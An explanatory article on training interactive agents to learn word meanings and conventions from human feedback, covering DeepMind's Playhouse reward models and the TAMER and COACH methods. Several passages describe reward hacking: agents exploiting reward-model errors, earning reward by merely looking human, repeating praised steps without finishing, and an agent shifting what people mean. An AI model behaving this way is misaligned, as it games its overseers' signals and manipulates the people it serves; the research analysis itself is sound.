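# Learning language and conventions from human feedback during live interaction

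## Symbols as agreements and the proposal to teach them through human feedback

Artificial agents are programs that act in an environment, for example by steering a robot, moving a game character or writing replies. A programmer can train a chess agent on a score fixed in advance. An agent trained with human feedback learns instead from how people react to it, such as when they approve, correct, rephrase, take over or give up. Developers use these reactions for many purposes, including teaching agents to use words and other conventions as people do. Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind gave this idea its general form in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021, revised 2022). They argue that machines will become fluent with symbols by taking part in human social life, and that people who interact with an agent live can give it a training signal that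 nobody could have written beforehand.

### What counts as "near"

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) uses the example of a person at a table asking an agent to set a cup down near them to explain why some everyday behaviour is so hard to score automatically. A scoring program would have to recognise the request in all its phrasings, accept every reasonable way of fulfilling it, ignore the colour of the cup, and define "near". If the limit were half a metre, a cup on the floor behind the person's chair would pass, while one slightly further away but within easy reach would fail. A programmer could add rules about reach, an open laptop, or a person with their right arm in a sling, but other situations would need more rules. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives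 a similar example, in which someone who says "Put the ball close to the box" probably does not want the ball inside the box, even though that is the closest place.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) used a rule of this kind. The group built a simulated playroom in which one player types an instruction and another carries it out, and for quick automatic tests they programmed success criteria for six very simple tasks. In the task "put an X near a Y", the program awarded a point if an X came within one metre of a Y at any moment in the two minutes allowed. People then played the same tasks without being told whether they had succeeded. They earned the point in 65 percent of episodes. When asked an object's colour, they gave an answer on the program's list of allowed answers 73 percent of the time.

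According to the researchers, people missed points because their sense of having finished a task did not always match the programmed definition. Some of the missing points may have more ordinary causes, such as clumsy steering, though a small child could do these tasks. The rule can also be too generous. A player who carries the ball past the bed and drops it at the far end of the room gets full marks.

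In another episode from the same playroom, one player was looking at a red toy aeroplane and typed a request to lift the object next to the magenta table. The other player went to the table, found a blue keyboard beside it and lifted that. The first player had presumably meant the aeroplane, but the researchers counted the episode as a success because the keyboard fitted the words of the request.

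### Tokens and agreements

Artificial intelligence developed with an account of symbols that hardly involves other people. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can be a component of a larger expression. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a collection of such expressions and has processes to create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Newell and Simon conjectured that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. By their definition, a robot that stores the label CUP-7 and uses it to guide its gripper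 has a symbol, even if no one else knows that label.

Santoro and colleagues object that this tradition treats reasoning as a game with meaningless tokens. That is a little unfair to the lecture, which uses the phrase to describe an early stage in the history of formal logic and makes designation central to the definition. The definition does leave out a second party, since designation for Newell and Simon is a relation between one machine and the things it can act on.

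The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had included a second party in his definition of a sign decades earlier. *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes him as defining a sign as something "which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". Peirce distinguished signs by what connects them to their objects. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait does. An index has a physical or temporal connection with its object, as smoke has with fire. A symbol is connected to its object only by agreement, as a flag is to a country.

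Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, a survey of robotics research, stress that Peirce's third term is the interpretant, not the person but the effect that a sign has on whoever perceives it. Santoro and colleagues simplify this to the interpreter. The distinction matters because the same person can take the same word differently on different days, so knowing who the interpreter is does not settle what the word means. Taniguchi and colleagues also complain that many scholars confuse the symbols of symbolic AI with the symbols of human society. In what follows, a symbol is something that stands for something else only because its users agree that it does.

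An agreement of this sort binds people. Peirce, in *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce*, resolved to treat a symbol of his own making as almost as binding as one that somebody else had introduced, and as more binding on him than on anybody once others had accepted it. But most speakers of English never agreed to anything, at least not out loud. The philosopher David Lewis, in his book *Convention* (1969), explained how there can be an agreement all the same. In plain words, a regularity in what a group of people do is a convention if

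- nearly everyone in the group conforms to it,
- everyone expects the others to conform,
- each of them prefers to conform as long as the others do, and
- some other regularity would have served them about as well, had they settled on that one.

Driving on the right is the standard example of a convention. Everybody breathes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that breathing is not a convention, since nobody breathes because others do. In an excerpt from *Convention* republished in 2016, Lewis classed using language as what he called a coordination problem, a situation in which people do well by matching one another's choices.

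The cup example involves two conventions. Dictionaries record only the first, which ties the English word "near" to closeness. The other is how close is close enough for this cup, at this table, between these two people. They settle it in a second or two, usually without noticing.

### Six traits

If symbols depend on their users in this way, it makes little sense to treat a machine as either having them or not. Santoro and colleagues instead ask how a system deals with conventions of meaning, and they list six traits of human behaviour to look for.

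People are *receptive*, meaning they can take up a convention that already exists, as when someone learns a new word from its definition. Many animals and most AI systems can do this to some extent. People are also *constructive*, meaning they make new conventions when these would be useful. For example, biologists coined the word "gene" for a unit of heritable variation, and a field of knowledge grew up around it. An agent would be constructive if it invented a term to make its explanation of an answer clearer.

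Symbolic behaviour is *embedded*, because the meaning of one symbol depends on the others around it. For example, when mathematicians adopted category theory, a common language for many branches of their subject, they also began to ask different questions about the older branches. Symbolic behaviour is also *malleable*, because people know that a meaning could be otherwise and sometimes change it on purpose, as when "mouse" came to include a computer device. By Santoro and colleagues' fairly demanding standard, a model whose understanding of a word shifts because researchers fed it new data has changed only passively, whereas people alter a meaning to get something done.

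They call symbol use *meaningful* when the user works with the sense behind a rule and can explain how that sense justifies each step. Their example is the rule "don't discriminate on the basis of race". A system that follows only the letter of this rule can delete race from its data and still discriminate much as before by sorting applicants by neighbourhood.

The last trait, *graded*, means that each of the other five comes in degrees. Young children, for example, pick up simple conventions long before they can devise useful ones. The traits together can be called symbolic competence, the graded ability to take up, create, change and explain conventions of meaning, as observers judge it from behaviour. Santoro and colleagues also assessed the AI of their day against the list and found it mostly receptive and passive. That assessment covers models of GPT-3's generation and is now out of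 date, but the list itself has held up better.

### From agreement to a training signal

The rest of the proposal uses a few terms from machine learning. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action or word. It assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has seen and heard so far. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human behaviour. Reinforcement learning lets the agent act and makes the actions that earned high reward more likely, where the reward is the number that training tries to maximize. In Go or StarCraft, a few lines of code can compute the reward from wins and losses. Where no such code exists, developers can train a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements, and use its output as the reward. Imitation usually comes first because, as *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* explains,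 if an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a human judge must watch about a thousand attempts before seeing anything to approve of.

Santoro and colleagues start from the claim that meaning depends on agreement. It follows that classical symbol-handling machinery does not by itself make a machine a symbol user, because the machine could manipulate tokens without taking part in any agreement about what they mean.

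Agreement shows in behaviour. The proposal here follows Ludwig Wittgenstein, who suggested that we understand language by looking at how people use words. Whether a person and an agent agree about "near" shows in where the agent puts the cup, whether the person then moves it, and where the agent puts the next one. An observer can measure all of this without examining the agent's internals.

Researchers can optimise whatever they can measure. Santoro and colleagues point to DeepMind's own game-playing programs, from AlphaGo through AlphaZero to MuZero, in which researchers gradually replaced hand-designed knowledge with general learning methods. This step of the argument relies most on analogy. All those programs had a score that code could compute, and the cup example has no such score.

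So people have to supply the score in the final step. Agents can imitate human experience collected in enormous datasets, and people can give them feedback signals "that cannot be programmed *a priori*" during live interaction. On this view, agents should learn with human partners because people already have the full variety of symbolic behaviour that an agent needs to handle. Children, who also learn by interacting with people, learn that speakers of their own language will know a word and others will not, and that they should discount the names an unreliable speaker gives to things.

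In 2021 this last step was a proposal without an experiment of its own. The paper's main example, the playroom agents, had learned from more than 600,000 recorded episodes of people interacting with each other, and nobody had reacted to the agents while they were learning. Santoro and colleagues also cite work by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) on text summaries as a sign that feedback can help more than a great increase in scale, but the judges in that work compared finished summaries and did not converse with the model.

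### The case for built-in symbols

A long tradition in cognitive science rejects the argument's second step. Its defenders say that behaviour is not enough, because some behaviour is only possible with the right internal machinery. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews the classic version of this objection, which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn put forward in the 1980s. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A system that combines symbols by rules is guaranteed to have this property, but a neural network is not. People can also produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences. And a child learns language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions.

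Santoro and colleagues reply that this argument assumes human behaviour is more orderly than it is. Even in simple artificial domains, adults get only 70 to 90 percent right when they have to recombine familiar parts in new ways, and natural language is probably not strictly compositional. A mechanism that guarantees perfect systematicity might therefore fit people worse than one that does not. Symbols also need not be discrete, since a speaker can make a word sarcastic through a continuous change of pitch. They add that those who consider a particular mechanism essential should build a system that contains it and show that it makes a difference in rich tasks.

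Later evidence has mostly supported them. Griffiths and colleagues, several of whom had long argued for symbolic models, conclude that neural networks now show compositionality, productivity and learning biases comparable to those of humans when both are judged by the same empirical standards. They still see a gap in compositionality, but it is smaller than it has ever been. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate a network's internal vectors with an explicitly symbolic formula, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, in which each element of a sentence (a filler, f) combines with a vector for its position (a role, r), and W and b only stretch, rotate and shift the result. When they replaced the network's own vectors with the formula's output, behaviour changed little or not at all, and they found such structure in all seven large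 language models they examined. They could also edit this structure. Given a sentence in which the clever doctor helped the lawyer, they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the model's vectors, and the model continued as if the lawyer had been the clever one.

This partly supports both sides, since symbolic structure does seem to matter for these tasks but nobody had to build it in. However, this is structure in Newell and Simon's sense, meaning which element is in which position. A network could have all of this structure and still put the cup in the wrong place for the person asking.

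The objection about speed of learning is the strongest, and it matters for live feedback because people are slow and soon tire of correcting a machine. Partly for this reason, *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) takes a middle position. It accepts that symbols are primarily tools for communication between agents, but still recommends a hybrid design because symbols usefully constrain what a learner will consider. Griffiths and colleagues instead propose that extensive prior training can give a network biases that later let it learn from a few examples. If so, most of the slow learning can happen before a person starts giving feedback, though how much of it can come from text alone is a separate question.

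### Has nobody written the signal down, or can nobody?

The phrase "cannot be programmed *a priori*" could mean only that nobody has managed to write the signal down. It could also mean, more strongly, that nobody can, because the interpreters determine what counts as correct and a programmer could not describe that standard without them.

Plenty of evidence supports the weak reading. The one-metre rule failed to match human players' judgments about a third of the time. The Interactive Agents Team found that agents DeepMind trained on scripted rewards did well on the scripted tests but struggled with live people. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) lists what it takes to program a reward for language: an expert programmer, detailed access to the state of the environment, and hard choices about how language should map to the world. The first two requirements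 may become easier to meet, since expertise gets cheaper and simulators can expose their state. But someone still has to make the hard choices, and a programmer who makes them alone imposes them on people who never agreed to them.

DeepMind wrote in 2022 that most AI researchers now think the nuances of such interactions are impossible to capture in code, but it offered no survey, and a widespread opinion would prove little anyway. Peirce's triad provides a better argument for the strong reading. If a program has judged every cup correctly so far, its verdicts were correct because the people involved would have accepted them. If two of these people start using "near me" to mean "on my tray" tomorrow, the program will be wrong, even though its geometry is correct. To stay right, it would have to keep track of what these people accept, so its standard would come from them.

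That argument works against any rule that mentions only cups, tables and distances, but not against programs that model the people. A reward model is one such program, a summary of past human judgements that can become outdated as the people change. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, suggests a more radical program. In his theory of virtual bargaining, people work out what a signal means by simulating the agreement they would reach if they had time to negotiate. His evidence is a game with three boxes, in which one player may mark a single box to help the other find bananas and avoid scorpions. With one banana and two scorpions, players mark the banana. With two bananas and one scorpion, they switch at once to marking the scorpion, and their partners understand, even though the experimenters form new pairs of strangers for every trial. The mark's meaning reverses without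 any feedback, and a computer program already models this reasoning.

So a standard can depend on its interpreters and still be something an agent could calculate. This is easy in the game because it has one kind of signal, a handful of possible messages and partners who want the same thing. Chater says the general case needs a deeper theory of bargaining than game theory now has. Even with such a theory, an agent that had guessed what "near" means to someone would need a way to find out if it was wrong, and the obvious way is through the person's reaction. The strong reading seems defensible if it means roughly that no rule fixed in advance can replace the people as the final check, though an agent with a good model of them may need to consult them less often.

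If the standard lies in the interpreters, an awkward consequence is that an agent can meet it by changing what they mean instead of learning what they mean. In *What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025), 36 people discussed with a conversational agent what certain words meant to them. The agent followed a fixed script with 20 of them, and a language model generated its replies to the other 16. In one scripted conversation about a "good" activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco, the agent first tied "good" to "thrilling", then mentioned that the friend was a keen amateur baker and that a local bakery was offering a sourdough class. Participants shifted their definitions in response to the agent's suggestions, especially once it brought in the friend's situation. This is thin evidence that an agent can change a convention, because the sample is small, the script steered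 people towards accepting the agent's first suggestion, and learning that a friend loves baking is a good reason to change one's mind about the last day without changing what one means by "good".

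## Replacing a programmed reward with human judgements of progress

Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team built agents that act on requests like the one about the cup, then trained them on people's judgements instead of a programmed score. Adam Santoro worked on both these agents and the paper about symbolic behaviour, and the project follows that paper's advice fairly closely. The project is the most direct test so far of whether such judgements can work where a hand-written reward cannot.

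### Copying people first

The agents first acted in the Playroom, the simulated room of the one-metre test, and later in the Playhouse, which has several adjoining rooms. Each player controls a robot avatar that can walk, look around, carry things and type messages. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers. Setters usually start from a prompt, such as "ask the other player to lift something", and make up a request that suits the rooms in front of them. This gave the team a wide variety of requests that it did not have to invent, including some that would be hard to write a scoring rule for in advance. For example, one setter told the solver to take any object and use it to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball would roll near the clock.

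For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the team recorded almost three years of play between people, with nearly 779,000 different instructions, and trained an agent on the recordings. They mainly used behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. The network receives everything a human solver had seen and read up to time t, and training raises the probability it gives to what the solver did next. Training does this by minimising −Σ ln π(aₜ | o₀ … oₜ), where π is the policy, aₜ is the human's action at time t, and o₀ … oₜ are the human's observations up to then.

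The agents improved quickly from one version to the next. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, plain cloning succeeded in 20 percent of episodes, according to annotators who watched recordings. The best agent reached 59 percent with live setters, though annotators again judged success afterwards. Part of its advantage came from a learned reward. A second network was trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a human's, and the agent earned reward when the network classified its behaviour as human. This already replaced hand-written rules, but the agent could earn the reward by acting like a person without completing the task. By 2021, more data and a better network had raised live success above 70 percent, about three quarters of the human level. The setters themselves judged these interactions, and they were not trying to make the agent fail.

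Cloning human recordings also teaches an agent the typing errors, clumsiness and lapses of attention they contain. DeepMind points out that cloning gives every moment equal weight, although a task may depend on a few key decisions. Better copying also does not reliably mean better performance. In the Playroom, the agents that did best on simple tests were worse than plain imitators at predicting what a person would do next.

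### Five million marks

In the next stage, people played setter while the imitation-trained agent played solver. In some episodes, a second person watched the agent's view, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators then reviewed recordings of these episodes, along with some of people playing together. They could move back and forth through the video and chat, and they marked moments when the solver had made progress towards the setter's goal or moved away from it. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 for every five minutes of play.

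So the feedback that trained the agent was explicit but not live. A stranger, rather than the setter who had made the request, judged later whether the agent was getting closer to fulfilling it, and most episodes had only one annotator. An agent can learn from such marks how people generally use "near", but not how the person it is interacting with uses the word. Even the general standard is imprecise. When several annotators judged the same human solvers in the Playroom, about 88 percent of individual verdicts agreed with the majority, and the researchers gave "near" as an example of a word that annotators could disagree about.

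Annotators had an advantage over live partners because they could see how a move turned out before judging it. Live partners have to react within seconds while the agent is acting, which makes it harder to tell what they are reacting to.

Under the guidelines, the solver received a positive mark when it completed an instruction or came closer to doing so, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, picking up the duck was progress and picking up anything else was a mistake. Speech was also judged, so a solver told to put the ball in the box could earn a positive mark by asking whether the setter meant the white ball or the red one.

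### Comparing moments instead of episodes

Much of the earlier work on human preferences had people compare two attempts at the same task. This is easy with text, since a model can write two summaries of the same article. Two five-minute episodes in the Playhouse may have different rooms, requests and conversations, so people find it hard to say which is better. The team therefore compared moments within a single episode.

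It used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. Each option has a hidden utility, U, and the probability that a person prefers option A to option B is

σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. In the team's "inter-temporal" version, the options are an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. A network computes U from all the images and dialogue up to each moment. If an annotator put a positive mark between the two moments, the team took this to mean that the annotator preferred the later one. A negative mark meant a preference for the earlier one. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

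- With only positive marks in between, L = −ln σ(U(later) − U(earlier)).
- With only negative marks in between, L = −ln σ(U(earlier) − U(later)).
- With no marks in between, L = C × (U(later) − U(earlier))², where C is a constant.

The team ignored pairs with both kinds of mark between them. When there are marks of one kind, the loss is small if the network gives a high probability to the annotator's preference. The squared term keeps utility level while nothing notable happens. (The formula in the main text of the paper has the two utilities the other way round and no minus sign. The pseudocode in the appendix has the standard form.)

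The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility,

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ),

where xₜ stands for everything seen and said up to time t. Over a whole episode of n steps the rewards add up to

(U(x₁) − U(x₀)) + (U(x₂) − U(x₁)) + … + (U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁)) = U(xₙ) − U(x₀),

because every utility in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The agent's total reward is therefore the overall improvement from start to finish.

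In one recorded episode, a setter asked the agent to take a tissue roll and put it in the bathtub. Here is how the reward could work for such a request, with made-up utilities:

| Moment | Mark just before it | Utility | Reward since the last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setter has given the instruction | none | 0.0 | none |
| The agent has picked up the roll | positive | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| The agent has dropped it on the floor | negative | 0.5 | −0.7 |
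| The agent has put it in the bathtub | positive | 2.0 | +1.5 |

The rewards add up to 2.0, the difference between the last utility and the first. For the pick-up, the network assigns the annotator's preference a probability of σ(1.2), or 0.77, and the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. If the network had rated the earlier moment 1.2 higher, the probability would have been 0.23 and the loss 1.46, so training would have pushed the two utilities towards the right order. For the drop, the probability is σ(0.7), or 0.67, and the loss is 0.40. The first and third moments have a positive and a negative mark between them, so that pair provides no direct training signal.

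An agent cannot accumulate reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll, as long as the network subtracts as much for each drop as it adds for each pick-up.

The sum is exact only if early and late rewards count equally, which they did not in training. The team used a discount factor of 0.96, so a reward loses 4 percent of its value for each step the agent waits. It is worth half after 17 steps, or about four and a half seconds if a step is one observation and the agent received 3.75 observations a second like its 2021 predecessor. A reward half a minute away would be worth about 1 percent of its full value. Human pairs took an average of 39 seconds per instruction, so an agent with this discount would have learned little from a single verdict at the end, while marks of progress gave it rewards along the way.

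The team also created a false example for about a third of the episodes, either by swapping in an instruction from another episode or by replacing the solver's words with words from elsewhere. Competent movements then became the wrong response to the setter's instruction, so the network had to take the instruction into account.

The team also tried a more obvious design, which predicted the marks themselves and rewarded the agent with +1 or −1 for each. It produced better agents than imitation alone, but significantly worse ones than the utility model did.

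### Practising with someone who cannot answer

The team considered existing reinforcement learning methods too unstable and data-intensive to train an agent on live people, so it used setter replay instead. The simulator rebuilds the house from a recorded episode and repeats the human setter's movements and messages step by step. The agent takes the original solver's place and can act differently, and the reward model scores what it does. During this training, the agent also kept learning from recordings of human pairs so that its behaviour would stay fairly close to ordinary human behaviour.

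A replayed setter cannot react to the agent. If the agent asks which ball the setter means, the reward model may well score the question favourably, since annotators approved of such questions, but the agent will get an answer only if the original setter happened to type one. The recorded setter may also walk off or move something the agent needs. When the team used replay to test its Playroom agents, it left out requests to hand the setter an object or to do two things in a row. Replay is poorly suited to conventions that two people work out together, because the setter's side of the exchange is fixed before the agent begins.

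The team also tried a simulated user, a second agent trained to imitate human setters. Solvers that trained with it did as well with live people as those that trained on replay, but worse on a set of recorded challenges with harder instructions. Unlike a replay, a simulated setter can respond to what the solver does, but its instructions have to be sensible, feasible and varied enough to be useful practice.

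### Back to live people

For the final evaluation, people played setter with the trained agents in real time. They gave about 3.5 instructions in each five-minute episode and reported after each interaction whether it had succeeded. The agent trained with human judgements succeeded 89 percent of the time, about 93 percent of the human solvers' rate. It did significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone. It also finished sooner, especially when following instructions.

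The agent's modelled reward rose steadily during training, including on held-out episodes, but an agent can also raise this score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The most important result is therefore that people who interacted with the agent themselves also judged that it had improved.

Live evaluation is slow and expensive, no two conversations are the same, and people may change what they ask for over time. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) proposed a more repeatable test, the Standardised Test Suite. Each agent continues from the same replayed situations and instructions, and annotators judge recordings of what it does. The version for the feedback-trained agents had 162 situations from episodes in which setters deliberately asked for things they thought the agent would find difficult.

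On this suite and on the scripted tests, a feedback-trained agent with 71 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) beat an imitator with 165 million. The team did not report a comparison of the two in live interaction. Training with feedback clearly helped more than doubling the network's size did, but the larger imitator may have had too little training data. A year earlier, the team had found signs that its networks would benefit from more recordings.

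A smaller study repeated the whole cycle for a single kind of request, building a tower. People first asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes. Annotators marked the recordings, and the team trained a reward model and a new agent. People then tried that agent in another 66,000 episodes, and the team trained again on all the marks. DeepMind reports that on a test suite made for this task, the imitation agent succeeded 28 percent of the time, the agent from the first round 57 percent, and the agent from the second 72 percent. Human players succeeded 61 percent of the time.

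The process is repeated because a reward model is reliable only near the behaviour that annotators have seen. A better agent gets into situations that its predecessor never reached, such as a tall tower starting to lean, and people have to judge those as well. Feedback on these new situations could plausibly explain the second round's gain, but the second reward model also had more than twice as much data. The team did not report training a comparison agent on another 66,000 episodes with the old imitator, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fresher feedback and how much from more feedback.

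### Six scripts against a crowd

For comparison, the team also trained agents by reinforcement learning on programmed rewards, using the six scripted tasks from its automatic tests: going somewhere, lifting an object, putting one object near another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something is in the room. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but poorly on the 162 recorded situations, which annotators judged. The paper describes them as struggling when they interact with humans, but its evidence is their performance in these recorded situations, and it does not report a live trial of them.

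By contrast, the agent trained on annotators' marks beat the imitator on all six scripted tasks, although it never received a scripted reward. On the task of putting one object next to another, imitation stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and training on human judgements then roughly doubled the success rate. Human judgement seems to have covered much of what the scripts measured, even though the scripts left out most of what people asked for.

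The agents differed in both the source of their reward and the tasks they practised, so the comparison does not show that programmed rewards were at fault. Agents with scripted rewards practised six kinds of request in template language, while those that learned from people practised whatever setters had thought of. One test called for a tower of white objects in the living room. An agent trained only to put one object near another may fail this test however good its scoring rule was, because it has never practised building. The team's explanation was that the scripted agents presumably could not generalise to the variety of human requests, which concerns narrow practice at least as much as the source of the reward.

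Narrow language probably also accounts for part of the gap. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) also used reinforcement learning to train agents on template commands, in this case to identify and position objects in a simulated room. These agents used BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Without further training, they followed instructions in people's own words at well above chance. Beating chance is a weak standard, and a program can check tasks like these, but the result suggests that training on scripted commands can transfer further if the agent's language model has already learned from the varied ways people phrase things.

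A fairer experiment would keep the requests the same and change only the reward. The team could have annotators mark attempts at the six scripted tasks, then train one agent on those marks and another on the scripts. Alternatively, programmers could write rules for several hundred kinds of request and test how well those rules work. The team reported neither experiment.

Still, human judgements cover a wider range of requests because an annotator can judge the tennis ball and the clock without any preparation, whereas a programmer has to write something new for each. Even the six rules the team wrote, for about the easiest requests it could find, had faults. The colour test could fail an agent for a reasonable answer such as "sky blue" if nobody had listed it. The lifting test needed a minimum height, which makes little sense for a table. When the team later corrected the counting rule, scores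 moved by up to 30 percent. DeepMind's 2024 project, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, trained agents to follow free-form instructions in many different environments, including commercial video games. Every new world adds requests that somebody would have to write rules for.

The contrast is good evidence that a handful of scripts is no substitute for human judgement across open-ended requests. It supports "cannot be programmed" in the weaker sense that nobody has managed it, but it is little evidence that doing so is impossible, since no one seriously tried to write the rewards at the scale on which people judged.

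### Where the judgements helped less

Feedback improved the agent's movement significantly more than its language output. The team did not establish why, but three factors may have contributed. Replay rules out real conversation, the human solvers whom the agent copied typed only about two words at a time, and the team gave reinforcement learning five times as much weight for movement as for language. In Santoro and colleagues' terms, the agent became more receptive, because it acted better on conventions that setters brought with them, but nothing in its training required it to make a new convention with a partner.

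The marks also favour steps that look good at the time. Annotators judge small advances and setbacks, and the method counts every mark equally. The team warns that an agent may avoid a move that people have often marked as a setback, even when that move is the only way to reach the goal. For example, when the task is to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, the guidelines list wandering into a different room as a mistake. But if the duck is in the pantry, the solver has to go there first. An annotator who has watched to the end can see that the detour was necessary, but marking it as a mistake, as the guidelines suggest, would teach the agent to stay in the bedroom.

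## Learning from approval and disapproval given while the agent acts

Unlike DeepMind's annotators, someone who presses "good" or "bad" while the agent is still moving cannot rewind. But this person is often the one who made the request, so their feedback could teach the agent what its actual partners accept as "near". To learn from this feedback, the agent first has to work out which of its actions each press is about, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

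### What a press refers to

Trainers press the feedback button slightly after the action they are judging. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. They trained a small wheeled robot that chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so by the time its trainer reacted to one action, the robot had taken between 6 and 24 more. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, concluded that people can label individual actions when several seconds separate them, but not when the agent takes several actions a second.

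Many actions get no feedback, and this silence is hard to interpret because the trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots learning a task and asked how they would help. Some would have held back on purpose, to let the robot become independent or to see whether it had really learned. A program that ignores silence misses this kind of teaching, but one that counts silence as approval will do so even when the trainer has stopped watching.

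A press can also be about more than one action. If an agent turns and walks away, a person may have to watch several steps to be sure it is going the wrong way. The disapproval could then be about the turn or the whole walk, and the press doesn't show which.

Even when the target is clear, people may praise or criticize the same action depending on the agent's recent behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and they rated each step live on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted all the dog's moves, so it was not actually learning. In the last of three runs, every participant saw it take a safe but roundabout route. People who had twice seen the dog walk straight through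 the green squares gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had already seen the roundabout route twice and −10.8 from those who had seen the shortest safe route.

### TAMER and COACH

Knox and Stone's system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), was an early answer to the problem of delayed reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that loses a game has to work out which of its moves caused the loss. But a person watching Tetris can see immediately that a badly placed block will cause trouble later. Knox and Stone therefore treated each press as a judgment that already accounts for an action's long-term effects.

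A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback a trainer would give for action a in situation s, and it chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up expected future feedback, because the trainer already considers an action's later effects when judging it. When actions come quickly, the agent divides credit for each feedback signal among the recent actions, according to how likely a person is to react after each delay. It does not update Ĥ when the trainer gives no feedback.

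Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, using two keys to give feedback during play. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while the other learning methods Knox and Stone looked at had made little or no progress. The best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after hundreds or thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better.

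Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they did not test this. MacGlashan and colleagues built their own system, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), around the idea. They modelled feedback as what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, and V is the average value of what the agent currently does there. Suppose that staying still is worth 10 and moving is worth 0. If the agent stays 20 percent of the time, V is 2 and the advantage of staying is 8. If it stays 90 percent of the time the advantage is 1, and if it always stays the advantage is 0. A trainer who reacts to the advantage will praise an action less and less as the agent takes it up. The same trainer may praise a mediocre action while the agent usually does something worse,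 and criticise it once the agent usually does something better.

This only partly matches the dog experiment. A dog that has always taken the roundabout route does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so the model predicts feedback near zero, but people gave it clearly negative ratings. They seem to have compared the dog both with its own past and with the task they had been given. Hilpert and colleagues also found both standards in their participants' answers. Some said a robot's aim had improved, while others said it could not even touch the box. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges when feedback equals the advantage. Real trainers follow that rule only roughly, so the proof does not guarantee convergence with their feedback.

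### An agent that keeps being praised

The difference between the two systems matters most when people praise more than they criticize, which they often do. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people pressed keys to judge recordings of a robot moving a soft toy. Half of the attempts were failures, yet the average ratio of positive to negative presses was 1.71 for a robot with a plain face and 2.65 for one with a cuter face. The difference between the faces may be due to chance (p = 0.061).

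If an agent treats praise as an ordinary reward to accumulate, it can learn to keep repeating a step that people like without ever finishing the task. TAMER and COACH avoid this problem because neither trains the agent to plan for future praise.

Once Ĥ correctly predicts steady praise, a TAMER agent has no error left to learn from and keeps behaving as before. But praise weaker than predicted can lead it to abandon a correct action. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to teach their robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward, and it drove forward. One reward was less than the robot had predicted, so its estimate for staying still fell below its estimate for moving.

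A TAMER agent always takes the action with the highest predicted approval, so Knox and Stone relied on criticism to push it towards alternatives. If it gets praise for everything, it may settle on one of the first things it tries.

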